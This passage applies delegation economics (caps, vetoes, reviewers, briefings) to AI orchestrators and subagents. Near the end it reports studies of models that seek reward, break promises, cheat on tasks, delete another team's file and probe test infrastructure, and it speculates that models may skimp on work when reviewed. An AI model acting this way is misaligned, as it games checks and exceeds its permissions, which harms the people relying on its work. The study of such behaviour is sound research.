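The orchestrator will have an incentive to overrule any order below the cap, because it can subtract the subagent's bias from that order. Once subagents expected this, their orders would be no more informative than cheap talk.

Alonso and Matouschek study a principal in this position. It always keeps the formal right to decide, deals with a long succession of agents, and honours their choices only if overruling one of them would damage future dealings by more than it would gain. To sustain the cap, it has to give up a gain of *b*². If it can't be trusted to do that, the best it can offer is a short menu of separate amounts. If it can be trusted to accept a reserve that differs by *t* from the one it would now prefer, then for small *t* each range of states is longer than the one below it by 4(*b* − *t*), instead of the 4*b* under pure advice. With a bias of 0.1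 and *t* = 0.02, the number of ranges rises from two to three.

An orchestrator may be able to make a binding commitment more easily than a manager can. A developer can set a spending limit in the permission settings before the run and give the orchestrator no tool for changing it later. The commitment is less credible if the orchestrator can edit the limit during the run.

Companies use spending limits similarly. Alonso and Matouschek mention firms where division managers decide on projects up to a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones. In the server example, the superior would have little to decide. Once the subagent has hit the cap, θ must lie in the top 2*b* of the range, and a subagent can credibly split a range in two only if the range is longer than 4*b*. A request for an exception, however well argued, therefore adds no information unless it comes with something the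 orchestrator can check.

### When a cap is the wrong shape

The cap's advantage depends on how likely each state is. If most launches are small and big ones are rare, the subagent's excess orders on small launches do the orchestrator a lot of harm, and its knowledge of big launches is seldom useful. For a constant bias *b*, Ball and Gao (2023) show in *Benefiting from Bias* that an interval is best if the probability density never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the density can fall by up to 63% each time the state rises by 0.1. Alonso and Matouschek show that if the density falls faster than the limit everywhere, the principal should grant no discretion and choose the average state.

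The condition is easy to meet when biases are small. The same two economists extended the analysis to biases that vary with the state, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) again showed that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

Sometimes the best set of permitted actions leaves out the middle of the range. Ball and Gao credit Melumad and Shibano with showing that two permitted actions can beat any interval if the bias changes enough from state to state. For example, a cautious subagent might prefer a reserve that moves only from 0.4 to 0.6 as the best level goes from 0 to 1. If the subagent can choose freely, the orchestrator's average loss is 0.0533. If the orchestrator permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the subagent picks 0.25 for every launch whose best level is in the lower half and 0.75 for the rest, and the average loss falls to 0.0208.

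Ball and Gao give another reason to leave a gap in the permitted reserves, which applies when the subagent must spend effort to learn the state. A subagent with a bias of 0.1 that hasn't read the logs would like to reserve 0.6. If the orchestrator forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, the subagent has more reason to read the logs, because once informed it will usually want a reserve close to a permitted one.

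The gap also does little harm to the orchestrator here, because an uninformed subagent can fall back on 0.5, which is the orchestrator's own best guess. An unbiased subagent would also favour 0.5 when uninformed, so a gap around its favourite would push the reserve away from that guess. Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

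### What an approval prompt does to requests

Many agent systems ask for approval of each action instead of fixing a range in advance. This gives the approver what economists call a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than handing over control, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The server example shows how that can happen. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the current reserve is 0.5. The subagent may request a different level, and if the orchestrator rejects the request, the reserve stays at 0.5. If subagents asked for what they wanted, a request for 0.65 would mean the best level was 0.55, and the orchestrator would reject it because 0.5 is closer. It would be willing to approve 0.7. But if it did, every subagent that found a best level between 0.5 and 0.6 would ask for 0.7. The best level behind those requests would average only 0.55, so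 the orchestrator would have to reject them as well.

One stable outcome looks like this:

| Best level | Subagent's request | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | What it wants | θ + 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | None that the orchestrator would approve | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.8 | What it wants | θ + 0.1 |

The inflation stops at 0.9 because the launches that lead to that request average 0.7, midway between 0.5 and 0.9. The orchestrator's average loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.01 if it had never asked to see the requests. The veto blocks some needless increases near 0.5, but the orchestrator loses far more on launches between 0.6 and 0.8, which get 0.9 because it would not believe a request for a smaller increase.

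This is a milder form of the strategic exaggeration in cheap talk. It did not arise with the yes-or-no choice about the backup data centre, but a subagent asked for an amount, a scope or a set of permissions can inflate its answer.

The result has exceptions. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, describes a model in which a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict. This requires that the prospect of rejection stop the agent from pursuing low-quality projects it would otherwise carry out, and that such projects be common enough. This might apply to a subagent prone to launching pointless jobs.

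The outcome also depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. Mylovanov proves in *Veto-Based Delegation* that a veto can reproduce any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives if the principal can choose the default, which is the action taken after a rejection. In the server example, the right default is 0.9, the same number as the best cap. A subagent that wants 0.6 asks for 0.6, and the orchestrator approves because a rejection would result in 0.9. It rejects any request above 0.9. The loss is 0.0087, the same as under the cap, and the orchestrator never has to approve a request against its own interest. Approval prompts in coding agents seldom have a default chosen this way, and a denial usually leaves things as they were.

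### A reviewer with the power to decide

Dessein also found that the principal sometimes does best to give control to an intermediary, who limits the loss of control that comes with delegation and still preserves enough communication with the agent. The counterpart among AI systems would be a reviewer model that receives information from the subagent and makes the decision itself.

A subagent with a bias of 0.25 can't give the orchestrator informative advice. But if it reports to a reviewer with a bias of 0.125, their biases differ by only 0.125, which is small enough for the subagent to report credibly whether θ is below or above 1/4. The reviewer then reserves 0.25 or 0.75, each 0.125 more than the orchestrator would choose from the same report. The orchestrator's expected loss is 0.0521, lower than if it gave the subagent full authority (0.0625) or decided alone (0.0833).

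The reviewer helps because it partly shares the subagent's aims. If its aims were exactly the orchestrator's, the subagent would tell it nothing informative, and the loss would return to 0.0833. The orchestrator also has to let the reviewer's decision stand, because otherwise the subagent would in effect be reporting to the orchestrator again.

In this example, an intermediary beats full authority only when the subagent's bias is above 1/6, and a cap beats both. With a bias of 0.25, the cap's loss is 0.0417. Reviewers seem more promising for decisions with no natural scale on which to set a limit, such as choosing among repair plans.

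### Setting limits without a forecast

The formula for the cap assumes that the orchestrator knows how likely each state is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, ask what a principal should do if it knows the possible states and the bias but not the probabilities. They look for the rule that makes the largest regret in any state as small as possible, where regret is the loss compared with choosing the best action in full knowledge of the state.

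Fixed delegation sets offer no useful compromise by this standard. If the subagent responds to the state at all, the orchestrator loses at least *b*² in some state. If the orchestrator instead fixes the reserve at 0.5, its worst regret is 1/4. So it should give the subagent full discretion over reserves from 0 to 1 if the bias is at most 1/2, and none if the bias is larger. The cap of 1 − *b* has the same largest loss as full discretion, *b*². An orchestrator can therefore adopt the cap based on a guess about the probabilities without weakening its worst-case protection if the guess is wrong.

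Randomizing the permitted set improves the guarantee. Suppose the bias is 1/2. With probability 1/3, the orchestrator fixes the reserve at 0.25. Otherwise, it lets the subagent choose any reserve from 0.5 to 1. The fixed reserve does well on small launches and the free choice does well on large ones, so the lottery's expected regret never exceeds 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed set.

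The best rule of all has a default reserve that is always available, a gap just above it that is always closed, and sometimes a range of higher reserves whose floor and ceiling are random. He and colleagues give the default as

*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½*e*^(1 − 1/*b*)),

and the worst regret is *a*₀². For a bias of 1/2, the default is about 0.408, the gap extends to at least 0.592, and the worst regret is 0.166. The gap is there because a subagent that found a very low θ would otherwise nudge the reserve up from the default. Leaving the default has to mean a jump, which attracts the subagent only when the launch is fairly large.

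He and colleagues also describe an equivalent procedure with an approval stage. The orchestrator draws a floor at random and must announce it before the subagent chooses whether to keep the default or ask to proceed. If the subagent asks, a lottery determines whether it gets the higher range or has to take the default. Unlike the approver in the veto example, the orchestrator doesn't judge individual requests, so the subagent has nobody to persuade.

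The benefit of this mechanism depends heavily on the subagent's bias. At a bias of 0.25, the formula gives a worst-case regret of 0.0594, compared with 0.0625 for full discretion. At 0.12, the improvement is less than a tenth of one percent, so for a mildly biased subagent, an ordinary grant of authority is about as safe as any rule. The worst-case standard also leaves out what the orchestrator has learned from earlier launches. Goltsman and colleagues found that randomizing has no benefit when all states are equally likely.

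### Restricted authority in the laboratory

Managers in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's Amsterdam experiment set limits of this kind when they delegated but ruled out some of the projects. Each cell below gives the manager's points and then the worker's, and *q* is the probability that their interests agree.

| State | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *q*/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
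| 2 | *q*/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | *q*/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 1 − *q* | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

Ruling out C helps the manager in the conflict state, where the worker then picks B and the manager gets 80 points instead of 10. It hurts both of them in state 3, where both want C and get only 10 points each without it. If workers always pick their own favourite from the projects allowed, the manager expects 10 + 250*q*/3 points from allowing all three, 80 − 50*q*/3 from allowing A and B, and 120 − 280*q*/3 from allowing only A. Full discretion is best when *q* is above 7/10, and allowing A and B is best when *q* is between 12/23 (about 0.52) and 7/10. Below 12/23, the manager should insist on A.

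Full discretion here also commits the manager not to overrule the worker. If the manager kept the decision at *q* = 3/4 and every worker said "C" in states 3 and 4, the manager would do better to choose A, since the two states are equally likely and A yields 120 in one of them. Because the manager can't do this after handing over the choice, the worker can safely use the information.

In the last ten of the twenty rounds in which managers had to delegate, they set these limits:

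| Probability that interests agree | All three allowed | Two allowed | One allowed | Best in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 66% | 29% | 5% | All three |
| 3/5 | 14% | 64% | 23% | A and B |
| 2/5 | 13% | 45% | 42% | A only |

The most common choice matched the theory at the two higher probabilities. At 2/5, most managers allowed the worker more projects than they should have. Allowing A and B lowered the expected score only from 83 points to 73, while allowing all three projects lowered it to 43.

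Managers adjusted the limits much more readily than the decision to delegate. Those who chose to delegate rather than ask for advice allowed an average of 2.7 projects at 3/4, 2.0 at 3/5 and 1.6 at 2/5. When managers could not set limits, delegation fell by more than half.

Workers mostly used their discretion as the theory assumes. When all three projects were open in the conflict state, they chose C in roughly 75% to 87% of cases and the compromise, B, in most of the others. If they had always compromised, managers would have had no reason to restrict them at any *q* above 3/8.

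Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also looked for resentment, because earlier experiments had found that people sometimes perform worse when somebody restricts them. Workers limited to A and B had a good opportunity to retaliate in state 3, where choosing A would take away both sides' last 10 points. They chose A in only 3% to 10% of cases.

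## What if each side knows something the other does not?

What an orchestrator already knows about the launch lowers the bias it should tolerate in a subagent with authority. If it has narrowed the best reserve to a range of width *w*, with every level in it equally likely, deciding alone costs *w*²/12, while full authority still costs *b*². Authority is therefore better only when

*b* < *w*/√12, or about 0.289*w*.

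Likewise, advice conveys something only if *b* is below *w*/4, and a cap is worth setting only if *b* is below *w*/2. The best cap lies *b* below the top of the range, and the loss under it is *b*² − 4*b*³/(3*w*). For a subagent with a bias of 0.12, the losses are:

| Width of the range | Deciding alone | Advice | Full authority | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
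| 0.6 | 0.0300 | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 0.0106 |
| 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0144 | 0.0067 |
| 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0144 | 0.0033 |

At a width of 0.3, full authority leads to nearly twice the loss of ignoring the subagent, and the subagent's advice conveys no information, so only capped authority still helps. With a range from 0.5 to 0.8, the cap is 0.68, and the subagent can choose the level it prefers only when the best level is below 0.56, which is a fifth of the time. Capped authority reduces the loss by about a tenth compared with the orchestrator deciding alone, which may not justify the tokens the subagent uses.

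The orchestrator can tolerate less bias from a subagent that learns the state imperfectly. Granting authority beats deciding alone only when the squared bias, *b*², is smaller than the variance that the subagent's evidence removes. With a width of 0.6, the orchestrator's uncertainty has a variance of 0.03. If the logs remove only half of that variance, the largest tolerable bias falls from 0.173 to 0.122. The limit depends on how much the subagent adds to what the orchestrator already knows, which may be little even if the subagent has read a great deal.

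### When more evidence makes a worse delegate

A better-informed subagent is always safer to put in charge if its bias is constant and the reserve can take any value. This need not hold for yes-or-no decisions, as *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows. In Xu's model, a principal sees an algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or passes the case to an agent, who sees the prediction and also has private evidence. For example, in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, high risk scores automatically trigger an investigation, and social workers decide the other cases.

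In the backup data centre example, with the same payoffs as before, the orchestrator would turn the backup on if the chance of needing it were above 1/2. The subagent gains twice as much from a needed backup, so it would turn it on above 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, only the subagent would turn it on. Suppose both start with an estimate of 20%, at which both would leave it off.

| What the subagent's evidence can do to the 20% | What it does with authority | Orchestrator's average gain |
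|---|---|---|
| Move it to 15% or 25% | Always leaves the backup off | 0 |
| Move it to 10% or 40% | Switches it on at 40% | −0.067 |
| Move it to 5% or 65% | Switches it on at 65% | 0.075 |

The middle subagent knows more than the first but does more harm, because its evidence is strong enough for it to act on but too weak to justify the action to the orchestrator. Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only if the agent's evidence can move the shared forecast past either end of the zone of disagreement. This condition is the yes-or-no counterpart of the 0.289*w* threshold, since both compare the size of the information with the size of the conflict.

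An orchestrator that decides each time whether to delegate is never worse off with a better-informed subagent, because it can keep the decision when delegating would be worse. A standing permission removes that protection. If a developer gives a subagent another data source without changing its authority, the subagent may move from the first row of the table to the second. For the same reason, Xu finds that requiring a human decision in every case makes some decisions worse than they would be with no human involvement.

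### Subagents that trust their evidence too much or too little

A subagent can also misjudge how informative its evidence is. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks which misjudgements a firm would want in an employee who makes decisions for it. The firm and the employee agree on how often each state and each signal occurs, and disagree only about how far a signal should shift beliefs. An overconfident employee shifts their beliefs too far, and an underconfident one too little.

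The firm's loss has three parts: the uncertainty that remains after the signal, the square of the employee's average bias, and the variance of the gap between what the employee does and what the firm would do on the same evidence. Confidence affects only the third. The launch subagent always reserves *b* too much, so if it reads its evidence correctly, the gap never varies and the third part is zero. Good calibration is therefore best for a subagent like that.

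The answer changes if the subagent responds too weakly to what it finds. In Espitia's numerical example, rescaled to the server, the best reserve is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the logs indicate the right one 80% of the time. The subagent wants 0.3 when the best reserve is 0 and 0.63 when it is 1.

| Subagent's view of the logs | Reserve if they point low | Reserve if they point high | Orchestrator's loss |
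|---|---|---|---|
| Treats them as certain | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.179 |
| Weighs them correctly | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.201 |
| Ignores them | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.251 |

On the same evidence, the orchestrator would reserve 0.2 or 0.8. Overconfidence pushes the sluggish subagent towards those levels, which cuts the loss even though the subagent's beliefs are wrong. An orchestrator that always reserved 0.5 would lose 0.25, so the subagent that ignores its evidence is slightly worse than no subagent. Espitia proves more generally that a firm delegates only to an employee who is confident enough, unless the employee is unbiased on average.

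Underconfidence helps in the opposite case, where the employee's wishes vary more than the firm's. Espitia gives the example of a risk manager at a nuclear plant who agrees with the director when danger is high but does too little when it is low. In either case the firm has to know both the conflict and the employee's confidence, and that is a lot to learn about a language model. An orchestrator that asks for the subagent's evidence and gets it can weigh the evidence itself, so it has less need to know how confident the subagent is.

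### What only the orchestrator knows

So far in the launch example, the subagent could take the orchestrator's knowledge for granted. But an orchestrator often has information the subagent has never seen, such as what the user said earlier in the conversation or what other subagents have found.

Suppose the best reserve is θ + *z*, where the subagent knows θ and only the orchestrator knows *z*. For example, the user might have told the orchestrator how heavily the company will advertise the launch, which moves the best reserve up or down by as much as 0.2. Garfagnini and colleagues describe a model by Harris and Raviv in which the two sides' information adds up in this way.

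With a bias of 0.04, authority has a large advantage if the orchestrator knows nothing of its own. But a subagent that has authority and doesn't know *z* will reserve θ + 0.04, so the orchestrator loses 0.0016 from the bias and 0.0133 from the missing information. Under advice, the subagent reports the same four ranges for θ as before and the orchestrator adds *z* itself, so the loss is still 0.0132, slightly less than the total of 0.0149 under authority. In this version of the example, advice is better whenever the variance of what only the orchestrator knows is greater than the gap between the two original losses.

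The orchestrator can try to fix this by telling the subagent *z* before it decides. If the briefing is accurate and the subagent believes it, the loss under authority falls back to 0.0016. But the orchestrator expects the subagent to reserve too much, so it has a reason to understate *z*. If the subagent allows for that, the briefing becomes cheap talk from the orchestrator to the subagent, and the orchestrator can credibly convey only whether *z* is above or below 0.08.

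| Arrangement | Orchestrator's loss |
|---|---|
| Authority without a briefing | 0.0149 |
| Advice | 0.0132 |
| Authority, with a briefing that the subagent discounts | 0.0065 |
| Authority, with an accurate briefing that the subagent believes | 0.0016 |

Even the discounted briefing makes authority about twice as good as advice. So the orchestrator's private information is mainly a reason to brief the subagent, and it becomes a reason to keep the decision when a briefing is impractical. A developer can make briefings more credible by having the system copy the user's message into the subagent's instructions, where the orchestrator can't distort it. Copying the work of a dozen other subagents takes far more tokens, though, and a summary of that work can lose details even if nobody has a motive to distort them.

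### When both have evidence on the same question

Garfagnini and colleagues study a principal and an agent who each have a separate signal about whether a project is good. Their model fits the backup data centre if the orchestrator has some evidence of its own, perhaps from a sales forecast, that is as reliable as what the subagent gets from the logs. With the same payoffs and a 40% chance of a need, their equations give these averages:

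| Who decides | Orchestrator's average gain |
|---|---|
| Subagent, using only its own evidence | 0.131 |
| Orchestrator, using only its own evidence | 0.160 |
| Both must approve | 0.192 |
| Orchestrator, after a yes-or-no recommendation | 0.199 |
| Subagent, after seeing the orchestrator's evidence | 0.223 |

Advice and authority gave equal results for this decision when the orchestrator had no evidence. When it has its own evidence, unconditional authority is the worst arrangement in the table because that evidence goes unused. Under advice, the orchestrator follows its own signal when that signal is very strong or very weak, and otherwise follows the subagent.

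The orchestrator could also hand over the decision only when its own evidence is inconclusive. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that this produces the same outcome as asking for a yes-or-no recommendation. A subagent that receives authority can infer that the orchestrator was unsure, and it acts on the same signals that would have led it to recommend the backup. Advice does better only if the subagent can send a third message, such as "probably", and here the gain is small, from 0.199 to 0.201.

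Requiring both the orchestrator and the subagent to approve makes the subagent less careful. Its approval then matters whenever the orchestrator approves, including when the orchestrator has strong evidence of a need, so the subagent approves even when its own evidence is weak. As an adviser, it affects the outcome only in doubtful cases, so it sets a higher standard. Garfagnini and colleagues add that a principal who could commit to disregarding some of its own evidence would do even better, because the agent would become more careful still.

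In the best row of the table, the subagent sees everything and decides. That result depends on a believable briefing, as it did with the reserve, and on how the shared evidence changes the subagent's use of its own evidence. Xu shows that giving the agent the most accurate prediction available can be a mistake, even if the principal can still act on that prediction itself.

An example with the backup shows why. The chance that it is needed is 50%, and the subagent's evidence is right 75% of the time. With authority, the subagent switches the backup on only if its evidence points to a need, which gains the orchestrator 0.25 on average. Suppose the orchestrator then commissions a forecast that puts the chance at either 30% or 70%, and passes it on. After a forecast of 70%, contrary evidence lowers the subagent's estimate only to 44%, still above its threshold of 1/3, so it switches the backup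 on whatever its evidence. The average gain drops to 0.225, and the orchestrator can't recover the loss by deciding alone. It would have done better to delegate without sharing the forecast.

In Xu's solution, the best prediction for a biased agent is often as accurate as possible in one direction and, in the other, just inaccurate enough that the agent still uses its own evidence. So a briefing that gives facts the subagent can't find, such as the user's plans, is safer than one that gives the orchestrator's verdict on the question the subagent is investigating.

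### Subagents whose work has to fit together

When there are several subagents, each one also doesn't know what the others will do. For example, one coding subagent might write the server side of an application while another writes the mobile app that connects to it. Each has to choose how many records to handle in one batch. The server subagent learns from the database which size suits the server, and the app subagent learns from tests on phones which size suits the app. If they choose different sizes, the software has to split and reassemble batches, which slows down both the server and the app.

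Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model this problem for two divisions of a company. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the sizes that suit each half, measured as departures from a standard size, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the sizes the subagents use. The server side loses

(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²,

and the app loses the same with θ₂ and *d*₂ in the first term. The first term measures poor adaptation to local conditions and the second measures poor coordination, with δ (delta) as its importance. The orchestrator cares about the sum. Each subagent puts a weight λ (lambda) on its own half and 1 − λ on the other, so λ = 1/2 means no conflict and λ = 1 means that a subagent's score depends on its own half alone.

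Under central control, the subagents report to the orchestrator, which sets both sizes. Under local control, they exchange messages and each sets its own. All the messages are cheap talk, and either way each subagent exaggerates how unusual its conditions are. The server subagent, for instance, does so under central control to make the orchestrator compromise less, and under local control to make the app subagent choose a size closer to the server's.

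Alonso and colleagues' formulas give the losses below, each as a percentage of what the project would lose if both halves always used the standard size. The last column comes from the same model without messages between subagents.

| δ | λ | Orchestrator decides | Subagents decide after exchanging messages | Subagents decide without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 15.1 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
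| 0.1 | 1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 99.2 |

Alonso and colleagues show that central control is better only when coordination matters and each subagent cares mostly about its own half. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, local control is better however large δ is. As coordination becomes more important, the orchestrator leans further towards a compromise, and each subagent exaggerates more to counter it. But messages between the subagents improve, because each has more reason to find out what the other will do.

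With λ at 0.6, however, the two arrangements differ by at most half a percentage point in the table. Whether the subagents can communicate matters far more. Without messages, local control is the worst arrangement in every row, and at δ = 1 it adds at least 25 points to the loss. If subagents can report only to the orchestrator, the orchestrator should either set the shared details itself or pass each subagent's findings to the other before they decide.

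*Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari, 2008) independently reached a related result. The difference between central and local control first grows and then shrinks as coordination becomes more important, as it does in the rows where λ is 1. When only coordination matters, the subagents and the orchestrator all want the same thing, so it hardly matters who decides.

Rantakari's thesis, *Essays in Organizational Economics* (2007), also shows that when divisions have unequal needs, lopsided arrangements can beat both of the symmetrical ones. If the app can work with almost any batch size so long as it matches the server's, the server subagent may be the right one to set both. In other cases, the best arrangement centralizes one decision and leaves the other where it is. The thesis also treats aligned incentives as a substitute for central control, because they help local control more than central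 control. An orchestrator might align its subagents by telling both that the finished application has to pass one joint test.

Sometimes the two halves must use the same number. Deimen (2023), in *Information and Authority in Multi-Divisional Organizations*, finds that headquarters should often make this kind of shared decision when both divisions matter about equally. But it can be better to give the authority to a much better-informed division, even if that division's own results count for less. She also finds that headquarters may get a better report on a shared concern if the division reporting it lacks information about its private concern. A subagent that has measured network speed, which affects both halves, can report it without distortion if it hasn't also looked up which batch size would make its own half score best.

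Handing over one decision can improve advice about another. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a principal and an informed agent who face two linked decisions. Web servers and database capacity are complements, because more of one makes the other more useful. If the subagent controls the database, the orchestrator expects it to choose a high level and raises the number of web servers to match. The subagent then has less need to exaggerate when it advises on web servers. Spare capacity in one of two interchangeable data centres instead makes spare capacity in the other less useful. Alonso finds that splitting control in such cases makes the advice worse, and that one party should decide both. Even for complements, splitting control is worthwhile only if the agent is inclined to overstate, as the launch subagent is.

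### Does a subagent try less hard if it expects to be overruled?

Keeping authority over a decision can also reduce how much anyone learns about the options. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, neither the superior nor the subordinate can tell a good project from a bad one without investigating. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and economists call the resulting drop in effort a loss of initiative.

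A small version of their model shows the size of the effect. An orchestrator and a subagent are looking for a way to repair a failing service. The orchestrator finds the repair it prefers with probability 0.6. The subagent chooses its own probability of success, *e*, which lowers its payoff by *e*²/2. Before that reduction, its payoff is 1 if the repair it prefers goes ahead, 0.5 if the orchestrator's preferred repair does, and 0 if neither side finds one.

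If the orchestrator keeps authority, the subagent's discovery counts only in the 40% of cases where the orchestrator has found nothing, so the subagent chooses *e* = 0.4. If the subagent has authority, its discovery always counts. The subagent would have gained 0.5 anyway in 60% of cases, so a discovery is worth 0.7 on average, and it chooses *e* = 0.7. Granting authority makes little difference to *e* if the orchestrator is too busy to investigate much. When the orchestrator's own chance of success is 0.1, the subagent chooses 0.9 without authority and 0.95 with it.

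Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested the idea in *The Lure of Authority* by having people play an authority-delegation game. Many of those without authority put in less effort than would have paid them best, so the loss of initiative was larger than self-interest explains. Those in control put in too much effort, and often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it away. In a lecture on the same experiment, Fehr (2010) reported that a substantial minority of the people without authority made no effort at all, despite the money on offer, and that people who were more averse to losses were more inclined to keep authority.

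*Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016), an earlier paper on the Amsterdam experiment, cites two other laboratory studies of this trade-off between initiative and control. The Amsterdam experiment leaves out the trade-off because its workers know the state from the start. Most of the calculations about the launch leave it out too, which is a reason to treat the advantage they show for caps and other controls as an upper estimate when the subagent has to work for its information.

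Theory doesn't always favour granting authority to encourage effort. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies an expert who wants the same outcome as the principal but may start with a different opinion, and whose payoff is reduced by the effort of investigating. In the simplest example, a correct choice between two policies is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An expert who is already 90% sure of the answer will investigate only if the effort reduces the payoff by less than 0.1, while one who is evenly divided will accept a reduction of up to 0.5. The principal therefore gains from choosing an expert who is less certain than the principal. In the full model, the expert should still lean somewhat towards the principal's view, because an expert with a different starting opinion also reaches different conclusions.

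Ilinov and colleagues find that the best choice of expert is the same whether the expert decides or only recommends. The expert loses no initiative in their model because the principal has no separate information with which to overrule a recommendation. They also cite work by Che and Kartik in which an adviser who disagrees with the principal investigates more in order to persuade. So the prospect of being overruled, rather than the lack of authority itself, weakens the incentive to investigate, and an adviser whose well-supported recommendations usually prevail may work as hard as one who decides.

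Probably none of this carries over directly to a language model. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates save effort because they find it unpleasant or burdensome. The company, not the subagent, pays for the subagent's tokens. How many files the subagent reads depends on its training, its instructions and the developer's limits on its reasoning and tool calls. If those are the same under advice and authority, the theory gives no reason to expect its effort to differ.

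The effect could return in two ways, neither of which requires the model to feel resentment. A developer might train a model with a reward that penalizes each token, in tasks where another model corrects its mistakes. Thorough work would then earn little extra reward, and the model could learn to skimp whenever its instructions mention a reviewer. Or the model might have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which a first draft that someone else will check is often less careful than a final decision.

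A developer can easily test for this by running the same subagent on the same logs many times. The developer tells it in half the runs that its choice is final and in the other half that an orchestrator will review it, then compares how much it reads and how accurate its estimates are. If the reviewed runs are worse, the developer can first try requiring a minimum investigation in the instructions. Managers can seldom do this because they can't observe most of an employee's effort. The developer should also monitor how much work the orchestrator does. Fehr and colleagues' controllers worked more than was worthwhile, and an orchestrator that keeps a decision and then rereads everything its subagent read is repeating the investigation.

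## What if the orchestrator does not know how biased the subagent is?

The best cap and the choice between authority and advice both depend on the subagent's bias, *b*, but nobody can look up *b* for a language model. At best, an orchestrator has a rough idea of how biased its subagents tend to be and how much their biases differ.

### Where a subagent's bias comes from

Some of the bias comes from the prompt, for instance when the orchestrator tells the launch subagent to prevent outages and doesn't mention idle servers. This bias is the easiest to estimate, because the orchestrator wrote the instructions.

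Training can produce a bias that is harder to see. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often another program) scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the goal its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

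To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used invented documents to train two copies of the same model to hold different beliefs about their grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

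With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. These versions had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that the public used, but they show that a subagent's bias can depend on who it believes will score its work. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may seek reward on tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat, so one model may need several values of *b*.

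A subagent may also cut corners. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as 62.8%. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's bias, because the rates vary so much among Google's own models.

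Better instructions remove only part of this bias. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after such warnings, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure.

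### What uncertainty about the bias costs

Suppose the orchestrator knows only that subagents have an average bias of *m*, with variance *s*². The loss under full authority, *b*², then averages

*m*² + *s*².

Uncertainty therefore adds to the loss even if the average bias stays the same. It also calls for a tighter cap. Summed over the states where a cap *k* binds, the benefit of raising it slightly is proportional to (1 − *k*)² − *b*². At the best cap, this benefit averages zero across the possible biases, so

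*k* = 1 − √(*m*² + *s*²).

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, derive this formula for the case where no possible bias is larger than the cap itself. If *q* stands for the square root, the loss under the best cap is

*q*² − ⅔(*q*³ + the average of *b*³).

For example, suppose the bias is 0.03 or 0.21 with equal odds. The mean is 0.12 and the variance is 0.0081, so *q*² is 0.0144 + 0.0081 = 0.0225. That makes *q* 0.15 and the best cap 0.85. The average of *b*³ is 0.0046, which gives a loss of 0.0172.

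| Bias | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap of 0.85 | Loss with a cap chosen for that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |
| 0.21 | 0.0441 | 0.0324 | 0.0318 |
| Average | 0.0225 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

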